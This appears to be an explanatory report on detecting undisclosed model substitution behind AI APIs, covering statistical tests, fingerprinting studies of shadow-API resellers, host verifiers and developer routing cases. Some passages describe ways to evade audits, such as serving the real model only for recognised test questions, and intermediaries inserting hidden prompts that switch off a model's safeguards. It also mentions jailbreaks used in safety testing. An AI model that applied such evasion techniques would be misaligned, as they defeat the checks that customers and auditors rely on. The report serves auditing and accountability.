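# Detecting undisclosed model substitution behind AI APIs and products

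## What counts as model substitution and what a customer can observe

Model substitution means serving an AI model, or a configuration of a model, other than the one claimed, without telling the customer. It is possible because most companies and researchers do not run large language models themselves. They send text to an application programming interface (API), name the model they want, and pay by the amount of text sent and returned. The model runs on someone else's machines, and the customer receives text and a bill. Evaluators often rely on APIs too. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that benchmarks such as HELM, a public comparison of language models, test models through third-party APIs, so a published score can belong to a model other than the one listed.

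### The path of one request

Suppose a law firm wants a summary of a contract. Its software sends a request containing the name of a model, the contract, an instruction, and a few settings. The request reaches a gateway, a company that distributes requests among several providers. The gateway picks a host, which runs the model on its own machines, and forwards the request to the host's endpoint, the network address where it offers that one model. The host's serving software may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer usually does not see). It then runs the model and sends the summary back through the gateway.

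Independent hosts can do this only with open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Weights are the billions of learned numbers that make one model different from another. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so most other sellers of that model are resellers, which pass requests to the developer's API.

The model can change at each service a request passes through. A gateway may send each request to a different host. According to its *Provider Routing* documentation, the gateway OpenRouter chooses by default among stable, cheap hosts, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A host that charges $1 per million tokens is therefore nine times as likely to get a request first as one that charges $3. A host that does not support one of the customer's settings can still receive the request and ignore the setting.

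Resellers have more ways to change what a customer receives. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such intermediaries "relays" in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They write that a relay can override the customer's settings, insert hidden instructions, add a search step, edit the answer before returning it, or send the request to a different model.

Finally, the host decides which weights to load. The model name attached to an answer is not evidence of that choice. In vLLM, a common serving program, the operator sets the name that the API displays, according to a reply in the forum thread *"served-model-name" and "model"*. The customer also receives usage figures, but the provider reports all of them itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists these figures as token counts (including hidden reasoning tokens), cache hits and service tier.

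### From weights to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, fragments of text that average about four characters or three quarters of an English word, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. To choose the next token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary (128,256 entries in Meta's Llama 3) and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(s_v / T) / Σ_u exp(s_u / T)

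Here s_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If only two tokens are possible and have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random with these probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

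Even without substitution, two answers to the same prompt therefore usually differ, and a single answer seldom settles which model wrote it. Rounding inside the computation adds small differences even with the randomness turned off. Some APIs also return the log probability, or logprob, of each token, which is −0.22 for the token at 80% and −1.61 for the token at 20%. A logprob is much more informative than the token alone because it is computed from the model's weights, whereas the text shows only which token was drawn.

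Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on fewer or cheaper processors. The rounding slightly shifts the model's output probabilities, and OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts.

The weights, their precision, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the serving software together determine the output. They are called the served configuration, and a provider can change any part of it.

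### What a provider can change

The clearest case of substitution is serving a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists a smaller model of the same family, such as one with 8 billion weights in place of 70 billion, and a model from a different family. It also lists quantized versions and fine-tuned variants, which are models trained further on extra data. Fine-tuning does not necessarily save money. Miao and colleagues warn that an intermediary could train harmful behavior into a model, or hide a system prompt that switches off its safeguards.

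Song catalogues the changes that do save money, and several of them leave the model's name literally true:

- The host can prune the model, which means skipping some layers or using fewer of its specialized sub-networks.
- It can shorten the context by dropping earlier turns of a conversation.
- It can put in a cheaper system prompt or cut the reasoning, the hidden working-out that many models produce before they answer. OpenAI exposes reasoning effort as a setting with values from "none" to "max", and lower values can mean fewer tokens. A provider that quietly lowers the setting serves the right weights with less work behind each answer.
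- It can accept unchecked drafts. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and the large model verifies them, and a host that skips the verification is mostly serving the small model.
- It can replay a stored answer to a similar earlier request.

In a silent update, the provider replaces or retrains the model without changing its name, so a customer who tested the endpoint in spring can be using a different model by autumn.

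Any of these changes can also apply to only a fraction of requests, which is partial substitution. If a provider sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute at random, the customer sees a mixture:

P_observed = (1 − ρ) · P_claimed + ρ · P_substitute

When a smaller share ρ of requests goes to the substitute, the mixture is closer to the real model's output distribution, but the provider saves less. The provider can also vary this share. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognizes known test questions and uses the real model only for those.

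### Disclosed routing, substitution and error

Not every switch is deceptive. OpenRouter publishes its routing rule, and its customers can fix the host, forbid fallbacks (the use of another host when the preferred one fails) and filter hosts by precision. A reseller may also declare that it sends overflow traffic to a named second model. This is disclosed routing, but the share of traffic the reseller actually sends to that model may not match the declared policy.

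Other discrepancies are mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention providers that implement sampling settings incorrectly, which changes the distribution of answers even though the weights are correct. An outside test of behavior cannot distinguish such a bug from fraud, so a failed test is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation. Miao and colleagues state that their test cannot distinguish a swapped model from an added search tool or another change in the serving software.

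Researchers disagree about where honest serving ends, mainly over precision. Cai and colleagues treat an 8-bit version of a higher-precision model as a substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes 4-bit serving, when the reference is 16-bit, as a cheat that keeps the same weights. In *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, hosts that advertise 8-bit weights or state no precision can still count as plain honest ones. Hosts that serve 4-bit weights go into a separate group, along with those that openly add their own system prompt or ignore the requested temperature. The same endpoint could therefore pass one audit and fail another even when the facts are not in dispute. Under the definition at the head of this section, the provider's claim is decisive, so serving 8-bit weights labeled "8-bit" is not substitution. The definition gives no clear answer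 when the provider makes no claim, and OpenRouter's list of precision levels includes "unknown".

### The money at stake

In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra, a large model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.028 on Astra and $0.00035 on Luna, one eightieth as much.

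A reseller that takes a million such requests a month at the official Astra price collects $28,000 and, if it is honest, pays all of it to OpenAI. If it sends every request to Luna, it pays $350. If it sends one request in ten to Luna, it keeps $2,765, a margin of almost 10% where it otherwise had none. The price gap is narrower at Anthropic. Its announcement *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $8 and $40 for its large model, against $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a full swap would save seven eighths of the bill.

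These figures best describe a reseller's motive, because resellers pay list prices. A developer that swaps its own models saves only the difference in running costs, which price lists do not show. A host of open-weight models saves processor time and memory, so it has more reason to quantize than a reseller, who does not handle the weights. Customers are more likely to notice a drastic swap, at least on hard tasks. A cautious cheat would accept a smaller saving by substituting a close relative of the claimed model or keeping ρ small.

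### What different checkers can see

Which check is possible depends on what the checker can get hold of.

| Access | Checks it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Comparing many answers with those of a reference; identifying prompts; watching an endpoint over time | Needs repeated requests; weak against small changes |
| Logprobs | Comparing the model's numbers token by token | The provider can withhold them |
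| A local copy of the weights | Scoring returned text under the claimed model; re-execution, which means running the model again on the same input | Exists only for open weights |
| The provider's cooperation | Re-execution with disclosed random seeds; cryptographic proofs about a fixed set of weights | The provider must agree and bear the cost |
| Attesting hardware | A signed report of the software, and if designed so the weights, that the machine loaded | Moves trust to the chip maker |

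A test can combine levels of access. *API-TAIL* needs only text from the endpoint, but it scores that text with a local copy of the claimed model, measuring how unlikely that model would be to write each answer.

Logprobs have never been available from every API provider. Of eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, seven returned some logprobs. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic returned none. Several providers had already restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full scores. OpenAI's API reference still lists logprobs as an option, but a developer reported in a post on the company's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that they are not supported for reasoning output and came back empty when the request specified a fixed answer format. A check that relies on logprobs can stop working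 even if nobody intended to obstruct it.

### How a statistical test decides

Because an honest provider's answers vary, most checks are hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, meaning that for every audited prompt, the endpoint's answers follow the same distribution as those of the reference, the trusted source of comparison. The checker then tests whether the observed answers would be too unusual if that were true. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it catches a dishonest one.

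Suppose the reference model, asked to name either blue or red, names blue half the time. The checker asks the endpoint 100 times and raises an alarm if blue comes up fewer than 40 or more than 60 times. An endpoint that always serves the reference model falls outside that range by chance in about 3.5% of audits, which is the false-alarm rate. A substitute that names blue 70% of the time falls outside it in about 98% of audits, which is the power. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, blue comes up 52% of the time and power falls to about 5%, barely above the false-alarm rate, so passing such a test is very weak evidence against partial substitution.

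The same test also flags an honest host in roughly 13% of audits if the host's default temperature or system prompt moves blue to 55%. With 1,000 questions and a range narrowed to keep the nominal false-alarm rate at 3.5%, it flags that host about 85% of the time, because the larger sample lets it detect the real difference between the two distributions. *API-TAIL* therefore replaces the single null hypothesis with a composite one: the provider counts as honest if any configuration from a set of legitimate ones could have produced the answers. A wider set protects more honest hosts but also lets more dishonest ones pass, so each auditor has to decide how much variation to allow.

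### The missing reference for closed models

Detecting substitution requires a trustworthy reference for comparison. For an open-weight model, the checker can download the published weights and run them, without relying on any seller's claims. The checker must still choose a precision and a prompt template, and some models are impractical to run. Gao and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B is too large for most users.

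For a closed model, the available reference is the developer's own API. Miao and colleagues used official APIs for 14 of the 16 models in their study and self-hosted endpoints for the other two, which were open-weight. *KBF* (2026), a method that identifies models by the limits of their factual knowledge, takes its references through OpenRouter with the provider fixed and fallback disabled, so the checker has to trust the gateway as well. Either arrangement can expose a reseller whose answers differ from the reference.

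Comparing a suspect endpoint with a reference endpoint cannot reveal substitution by the developer when both are the same endpoint. The null hypothesis that they serve the same model is then true whatever the endpoint serves. Logprobs do not help, since Cai and colleagues' check requires the reference model's weights. Re-execution requires the weights, the complete input including hidden instructions, and the random seed. Song observes that the customer of a closed model has none of these.

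Gao and colleagues suggest a weaker comparison, using the same API at an earlier date as the reference. This can reveal that something changed, but not whether the earlier version was the advertised one. Where partner clouds also run a closed model, as Amazon and Google do with Claude, a customer could compare the services with each other. A difference would show that they do not serve the same configuration, but not which of them, if either, matches the developer's description. To verify that a closed model is the advertised one, the customer needs evidence that only the developer can supply.

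## What has been measured among resellers and third-party hosts

Resellers of closed models are easier to check than developers, because anyone can buy the same model from both and compare the answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of what they call shadow APIs.

### Shadow APIs and the papers that used them

A shadow API sells indirect access to closed models and bypasses the developer's regional restrictions. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. The service must also sell access under its own credentials and not document its upstream route. The definition therefore excludes OpenRouter, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and software that forwards a customer's own key.

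The researchers began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. They found 92 projects that called a language-model API, including 21 that called at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those shadow APIs' addresses, collected new addresses from the repositories they found, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review at a conference or journal. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared.

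The 187 papers were counted because their code points to such a service. Nobody has shown how many of them report results from the wrong model.

For the direct audit, Zhang and colleagues chose three of the 17 services (labeled A, E and H) because they were popular and accessible and offered all the models of interest. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each service (three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek), for a total of 24 endpoints. Service E draws on more than 54 upstream suppliers and openly labels some of its offers as reverse-engineered or distilled. The researchers bought only the offers that E labeled official, so the results for E describe the better end of its catalog.

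### What the fingerprints matched

The main identity check was LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen prompts and finds the closest match among known models (60 in this study). Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one sold: five of eight at A, two at E and four at H. Three more matched the model sold, but at a distance more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

The eleven mismatches differ in what they suggest about motive:

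- Four point to small open-weight models. GPT-5 at A and E matched GLM-4-9B, GPT-4o-mini at H matched Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-Chat at H matched Gemma-2-9B.
- Three point to a lesser or older model from the same developer. DeepSeek-Reasoner at A and H matched DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before answering, and DeepSeek-Chat at A matched an earlier version.
- Four point to a larger or newer model. GPT-4o-mini at A matched GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini at H matched GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at A and E matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

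Saving money does not explain the last group, because OpenAI charged five times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini. A reseller paying list prices would lose money by serving GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Either the tool misidentified closely related models or the resellers forwarded requests for an old model to its successor.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first group in 3% of trials and missed the substitution in 5%. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving their advertised models would produce about one mismatch, so chance cannot account for eleven. However, the first group covered only three models, which did not include GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini.

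A fingerprint mismatch is also stronger evidence than the tool's identification of a substitute. GPT-5 at A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The supposed substitute, a model with 9 billion weights, should have fallen much further behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep pace with the claimed model on standard tasks, but it seems at least as likely that the answers came from a stronger model outside the tool's list, or from GPT-5 under altered settings. They acknowledge that a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it. They use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint, regardless of the operator's intent.

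They also applied the statistical test from Gao and colleagues' *Model Equality Testing*, which compares samples of answers. Gao's team had used it on 31 Llama endpoints. The test detected a difference from the official API in 40 of their 66 comparisons. It missed 19% of substitutes in the controlled trials, so a pass is weaker evidence than a rejection.

### Changes in accuracy and safety behavior

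On mathematics and graduate-level science questions, average accuracy fell by 2.6 points at E, 6.5 at H and 9.8 at A. The largest drops were in reasoning models. At A, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points on AIME and DeepSeek-Reasoner lost 39. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of a few points means little, but a 40-point loss is 12 problems per run, which is too many to attribute to luck over three runs.

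The most striking accuracy loss occurred at endpoints whose fingerprints matched the claimed model. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. On a legal reasoning task, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the services than through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. That would explain the matching fingerprints, but the equality test found no difference for the same three endpoints on AIME, where missing reasoning should lower scores most. Each service also agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. Three operators cutting costs independently would be unlikely to produce such similar figures. A shared upstream supplier could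 explain them, as could a setting that all three resellers handle differently from Google's API.

To test safety, the researchers sent harmful requests disguised by four known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. Under a jailbreak that reverses the characters of a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the services, so a safety study using the services would have underestimated the risk. Some scores were higher through the services. Under another jailbreak, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 through the official API to only 0.04 through service A.

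In a regression across the 24 endpoints, price relative to the official price did not predict the loss of accuracy. The researchers say this refutes the idea that expensive services are more faithful, but that conclusion is too strong for a sample of three sellers. They are more careful with their findings on identity and behavior, which they apply only to services A, E and H and not to the other 14.

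### A reseller's own count

A company that itself sells API access reported a much lower figure. BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) covers 171 reseller endpoints and 625 test runs over two weeks in April 2026. Ten endpoints (5.8%) showed at least one sign of substitution. A stricter rule that required repeated signs flagged 2 of 149 endpoints (1.3%).

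BazaarLink benefits if buyers believe that resold access is mostly sound, but it also benefits from their doubts, because it runs a public testing tool. It does not name the endpoints, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. In a small validation, the method caught 17 of 18 staged substitutions and raised no false alarms on six genuine models. Even a method that wrongly flagged 39% of genuine models would raise no false alarms in a test of six about one time in twenty.

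Much of the gap between 5.8% and 45.8% could come from differences in sampling and in what each study counted. BazaarLink Research made fewer than four runs per endpoint and reported a substitution only when independent kinds of evidence agreed, which reduces false alarms but also misses real substitutions. Zhang and colleagues tested three services in depth, all in the restricted-region trade, and counted any fingerprint mismatch. Eight endpoints at one service are also not independent samples, because one operator's habits can affect them all.

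### Vendor checks for open-weight models

Hosts of open-weight models can load the right weights and still serve them badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began testing other companies' Kimi endpoints after users complained about unreliable tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model to outside software, such as a search engine, and a single wrong call can make an agent fail the whole task.

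Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those of the official API. Its trigger score measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one:

F1 = 2 · TP / (N_host + N_official)

TP is the number of requests on which both the host and the official API call a tool, and each N is the number on which one of them does. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls that have the correct format. Because sampling is random, even repeated runs of the official API do not fully agree. For Kimi K2 Thinking, they averaged 76%, so Moonshot AI accepts any host above 73%.

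In the tables of November 15, 2025, two of eleven outside hosts of Kimi K2 Thinking fell below that threshold, and schema accuracy ranged from 83% to 100%. For an earlier model, Kimi K2 0905, two of twelve hosts failed the trigger test, and schema accuracy ranged from 72% to 100%.

The tool-call counts behind a failing score can suggest its cause. The host Chutes scored 68.1% on K2 Thinking, with 3,657 tool calls against 1,958 from the official API. The scoring formula implies that about 1,912 calls matched, so Chutes reproduced nearly every official call and added about 1,700 more. That looks more like a fault in the host's tool handling than a weaker model. Nebius, which scored 50.6% on K2 0905, made only 644 calls against the official API's 1,274.

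Low schema accuracy often has an ordinary explanation too. Moonshot AI tested the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang, which scored 76% and 73% on K2 0905. Four commercial hosts scored between 72% and 73%, and they may have run standard software without guided encoding, which forces the output into the required format. The official API also rewrites the identifiers of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, a step not included in the downloaded weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi K2 against this verifier, recommends a newer chat template, the file that converts a conversation into the model's input format.

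Moonshot AI later widened the check. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, misused sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. The new version first tests whether a host enforces the required settings, then runs benchmarks for reading images, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and programming. Long answers expose quantization damage and memory bugs that short tests miss. The official API scores 98.4% on AIME 2025, for instance, and a host should come close to that. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot AI also sells access to Kimi, so it is judging its competitors against its own product, although anyone can rerun the published parts.

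### The latest spread between hosts

The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on November 9, 2026, covers 103 endpoints for six open-weight models, including Kimi K3. The company uses its own deployment of the official weights as the reference. It runs three tests on each endpoint (tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents), expresses each score as a percentage of the reference's score, and averages the three percentages. Twenty-four endpoints scored below the reference by a statistically significant margin. With 95% intervals, two or three would do so by chance even if all 103 matched the reference.

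At the index's launch in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) traced low scores to configuration. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the reference score or less on the science test. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. A host with only that fault would get 59%, 100% and 100% of the reference score on the index's three parts, or 86% overall. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

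Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the index's results as dated snapshots, and a host can change its setup the next day. The overall score has an average uncertainty of ±4.3 points, so the index cannot detect a mild loss from quantization.

### Benchmark scores as evidence of identity

Different models can do equally well on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at service H, on its own. It scored 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who checked service H with those questions alone would have had no reason for suspicion. The gap was wider on AIME, 3.3% against 14.4%, but still only about three problems out of 30.

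Endpoints can also differ measurably without a visible effect on scores. In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent compared six third-party endpoints for a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own API. They sent 12 fixed prompts 50 times each and compared how often each answer appeared. All six endpoints differed from the official API, while a second sample from the official API did not. Across the endpoints, the size of the difference had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Like Miao and colleagues, they could not tell from the text what had changed.

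A low score shows that the customer is getting worse results than the reference delivers, which may be all a buyer needs to know. A normal score rules out only substitutes that would do worse on that particular test, and only if the host does not reserve the real model for known test questions.

### Why no figure here is a market rate

| Source | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
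| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 shadow APIs | Fingerprint of another model | 11 |
| BazaarLink Research | 171 unnamed reseller endpoints | At least one sign of substitution | 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | 6 third-party DeepSeek endpoints | Different answer frequencies | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis | 103 endpoints for 6 open-weight models | Accuracy below the reference | 24 |

These results cannot be pooled because they measure different things. The last two rows include hosts that may have loaded exactly the weights they advertise and disclosed every change they made. None of the four is a random sample of the market, and nobody has a complete list of sellers to draw one from. Shadow APIs open and close within months, and the services found in researchers' code may differ from those businesses use.

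Even a perfect count of endpoints would leave out how much traffic each one carries. The share of all requests that a substitute answers is

Σ_i w_i · ρ_i

where w_i is endpoint i's share of the market's requests and ρ_i is the fraction of them that it sends to a substitute. If 10 of 171 endpoints substitute every request, the customers affected could be 1% of the market or half of it, depending on whether those ten are obscure or popular. No study here measured either quantity.

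## Routing, fallback and silent updates by developers themselves

Developers can measure what share of their traffic they divert or alter, and two such figures became public in 2026. In June, Anthropic planned to weaken its model Claude Fable 5 on about 0.03% of traffic without telling users. In August, OpenAI mistakenly sent about 3% of certain ChatGPT requests to a smaller model.

A developer's product may respond with a model other than the one selected. A router may pick a model for each message, or a safety system may send a risky request to a less capable model. A smaller model may take over when a user reaches a usage limit. The developer may redirect a retired model's name to its successor, and a fault may send requests to the wrong machines.

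### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced an automatic router with GPT-5 in August 2025. A fault in the router soon sent some queries to weaker models, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5 Faults and Restores GPT-4 Access as Enterprise Demand Soars*. The Decoder reported that some users also suspected the company of steering costly requests to cheaper models.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would "soon" also send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. The company said it was doing this because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

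On September 27, users reported that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety, according to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, one user's reconstruction of events. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. In his statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the router switched models for single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" was broader than the acute distress described in the first announcement.

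OpenAI had disclosed the policy but not the individual switches. Users could not see during a conversation which answers fell under the policy, so each unannounced switch was still a substitution, even though the announcement could be read as a public exception to every model name in the menu. Asking ChatGPT which model is answering is a poor way to find out, because a model can generate a wrong answer about its own identity.

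Usage limits cause a different kind of switch. On July 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced the fallback model for users who exceed their GPT-5.5 allowance, which users cannot select themselves, according to Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT*. OpenAI has also removed some automatic switches. In December 2025, it stopped sending harder questions from free and Go users to a more powerful model, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Since September 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers no longer drop to a smaller voice model when they reach their limit, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026).

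### Switches tied to an account

On February 12, 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that it had slowed down and turned on logging. The subscriber had been using GPT-5.3-Codex, but the log listed the model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, according to the post *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI had written that automated classifiers would look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and might affect legitimate security work. A message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* described a plan to notify users "that they are being rerouted due to these checks". The plan implies that Codex had not been notifying users everywhere, so the earlier switches made without notice count as undisclosed substitutions, even if they were made for safety. Under the API policy quoted in the same thread, a customer would get an error code instead of another model's answer.

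OpenAI describes a more open design for GPT-5.6. A flagged request waits for an additional check, and the user can choose to retry it with the faster, less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only this control, and ChatGPT switched models by another route in August 2026.

A ChatGPT Pro subscriber posted a network log in the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded and routed to the 5.5* (2026). The request named gpt-5-6-pro, but the resolved_model_slug field contained gpt-5-5-mini. Another user in the thread reported that such answers were still labelled "5.6 Sol used". In a second thread, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a poster thanked OpenAI for acknowledging and fixing a regression (a fault introduced by a software change) that had moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking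 turns to GPT-5.5-mini.

Account restrictions are another possible cause. In its reply in the first thread, OpenAI said it may temporarily limit access to certain models because of account activity, even for paying subscribers, but it declined to describe the checks. OpenAI attributed the regression to a bug. A deliberate limit would be substitution if the label still named the model the customer had paid for.

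The 3% average gives little idea of what any one customer experienced. If the fault had affected turns at random, a user who sent 50 messages would have had a 78% chance of receiving at least one answer from the small model. But the subscriber who posted the first log described losing the Pro model entirely. If the fault was concentrated in certain accounts, an auditor testing only a few unaffected accounts would have found nothing.

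### Visible and invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners, but adds classifiers that check each request. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a request in the apps that triggers a classifier goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

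The card's first version made an exception for requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. Fable 5 would answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective by one of three methods:

- changing the prompt;
- applying steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction;
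- using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights.

The user would not be told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The model name on those answers would have been correct, because Anthropic was altering the served configuration rather than swapping the model. An outside audit would probably have missed the change. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have had only a 26% chance of including an affected request. An auditor who asked specifically about training infrastructure would still have needed an unweakened reference for comparison, and the public had no access to Mythos 5.

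*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers objected within hours because a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best. Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologized. Its developer account gave the reasoning in a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic expected the visible version to block more harmless requests at first, because an invisible safeguard can be narrower and produce fewer false positives.

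That is a real drawback, but secrecy caused problems for everyone who tests models. One developer replied that the silent version had made it impossible to know whether evaluation results were comparable, whereas a visible fallback lets testers sort answers by the model that produced them. Sorting matters because, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on tasks that trigger the classifiers.

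Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules. Opus 5 now takes over from Fable for biology, chemistry and language-model development, and Opus 4.8 does so for offensive cybersecurity. The apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that produced it, and users can turn automatic switching off. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. On the API, Fable refuses a flagged request unless the developer has configured a fallback, and Anthropic charges for the fallback answer at the Opus rate. This routing is disclosed, whereas the hidden limits of June were a substitution on each affected request, even though Anthropic had described them on one page of a 319-page document.

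### Old names with new weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, routinely changes the weights served under an existing model name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records at least ten such changes for deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026.

The way DeepSeek names and updates its models could explain some of the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found in shadow APIs. By late September 2025, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner were two modes of one model, without and with a reasoning step. The two services whose DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat may therefore have been using the right weights with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek also changed the weights behind both names on September 22, September 29 and December 1, around the time of the audit. The endpoint that matched an earlier version of DeepSeek-Chat may not have been updated yet.

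DeepSeek (2026) went further. It announced on September 10, 2026 that from September 14 it would route every request for its larger model, deepseek-v4-pro, to the smaller V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. It also emailed its API customers, one of whom posted the message online (lionkor, 2026). DeepSeek said it was making the change because V4.1 Flash had beaten V4 Pro in tests of performance, cost and speed.

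Developers replied that better average results did not settle whether Flash suited their own uses. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) cites one who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro and did not want to start testing Flash in production. Another, who ran education software, had to repeat a content-safety review whenever the model changed. DeepSeek then dropped the plan "in response to user demand" and kept V4 Pro available.

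DeepSeek redirected the smaller model's old name. A program that sent the name deepseek-v4-flash from April to mid-September 2026 received answers from three sets of weights: a preview, a version retrained in July, and V4.1 Flash. Such a change can be large. When DeepSeek updated the weights behind deepseek-flash on October 17, the model's score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 36.8% to 42.6%. DeepSeek announced each change, but customers may not notice because their programs keep working.

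OpenAI does the same on a smaller scale. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant that changed the model's style in both ChatGPT and the API under the same name. One name can also cover two versions at once. OpenAI explained in its system card *GPT-5.6* (August 6, 2026) that ChatGPT had received a new GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version. Anyone who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Codex that week was therefore testing a different version from the one in ChatGPT.

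### Faults that the developer did not notice

Claude's users began reporting worse answers in August 2025. Three separate infrastructure bugs caused the problem, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarizes Anthropic's postmortem. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, one put odd characters or broken code into answers, and one made the system select lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On September 12, Anthropic announced in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It published the postmortem by September 17.

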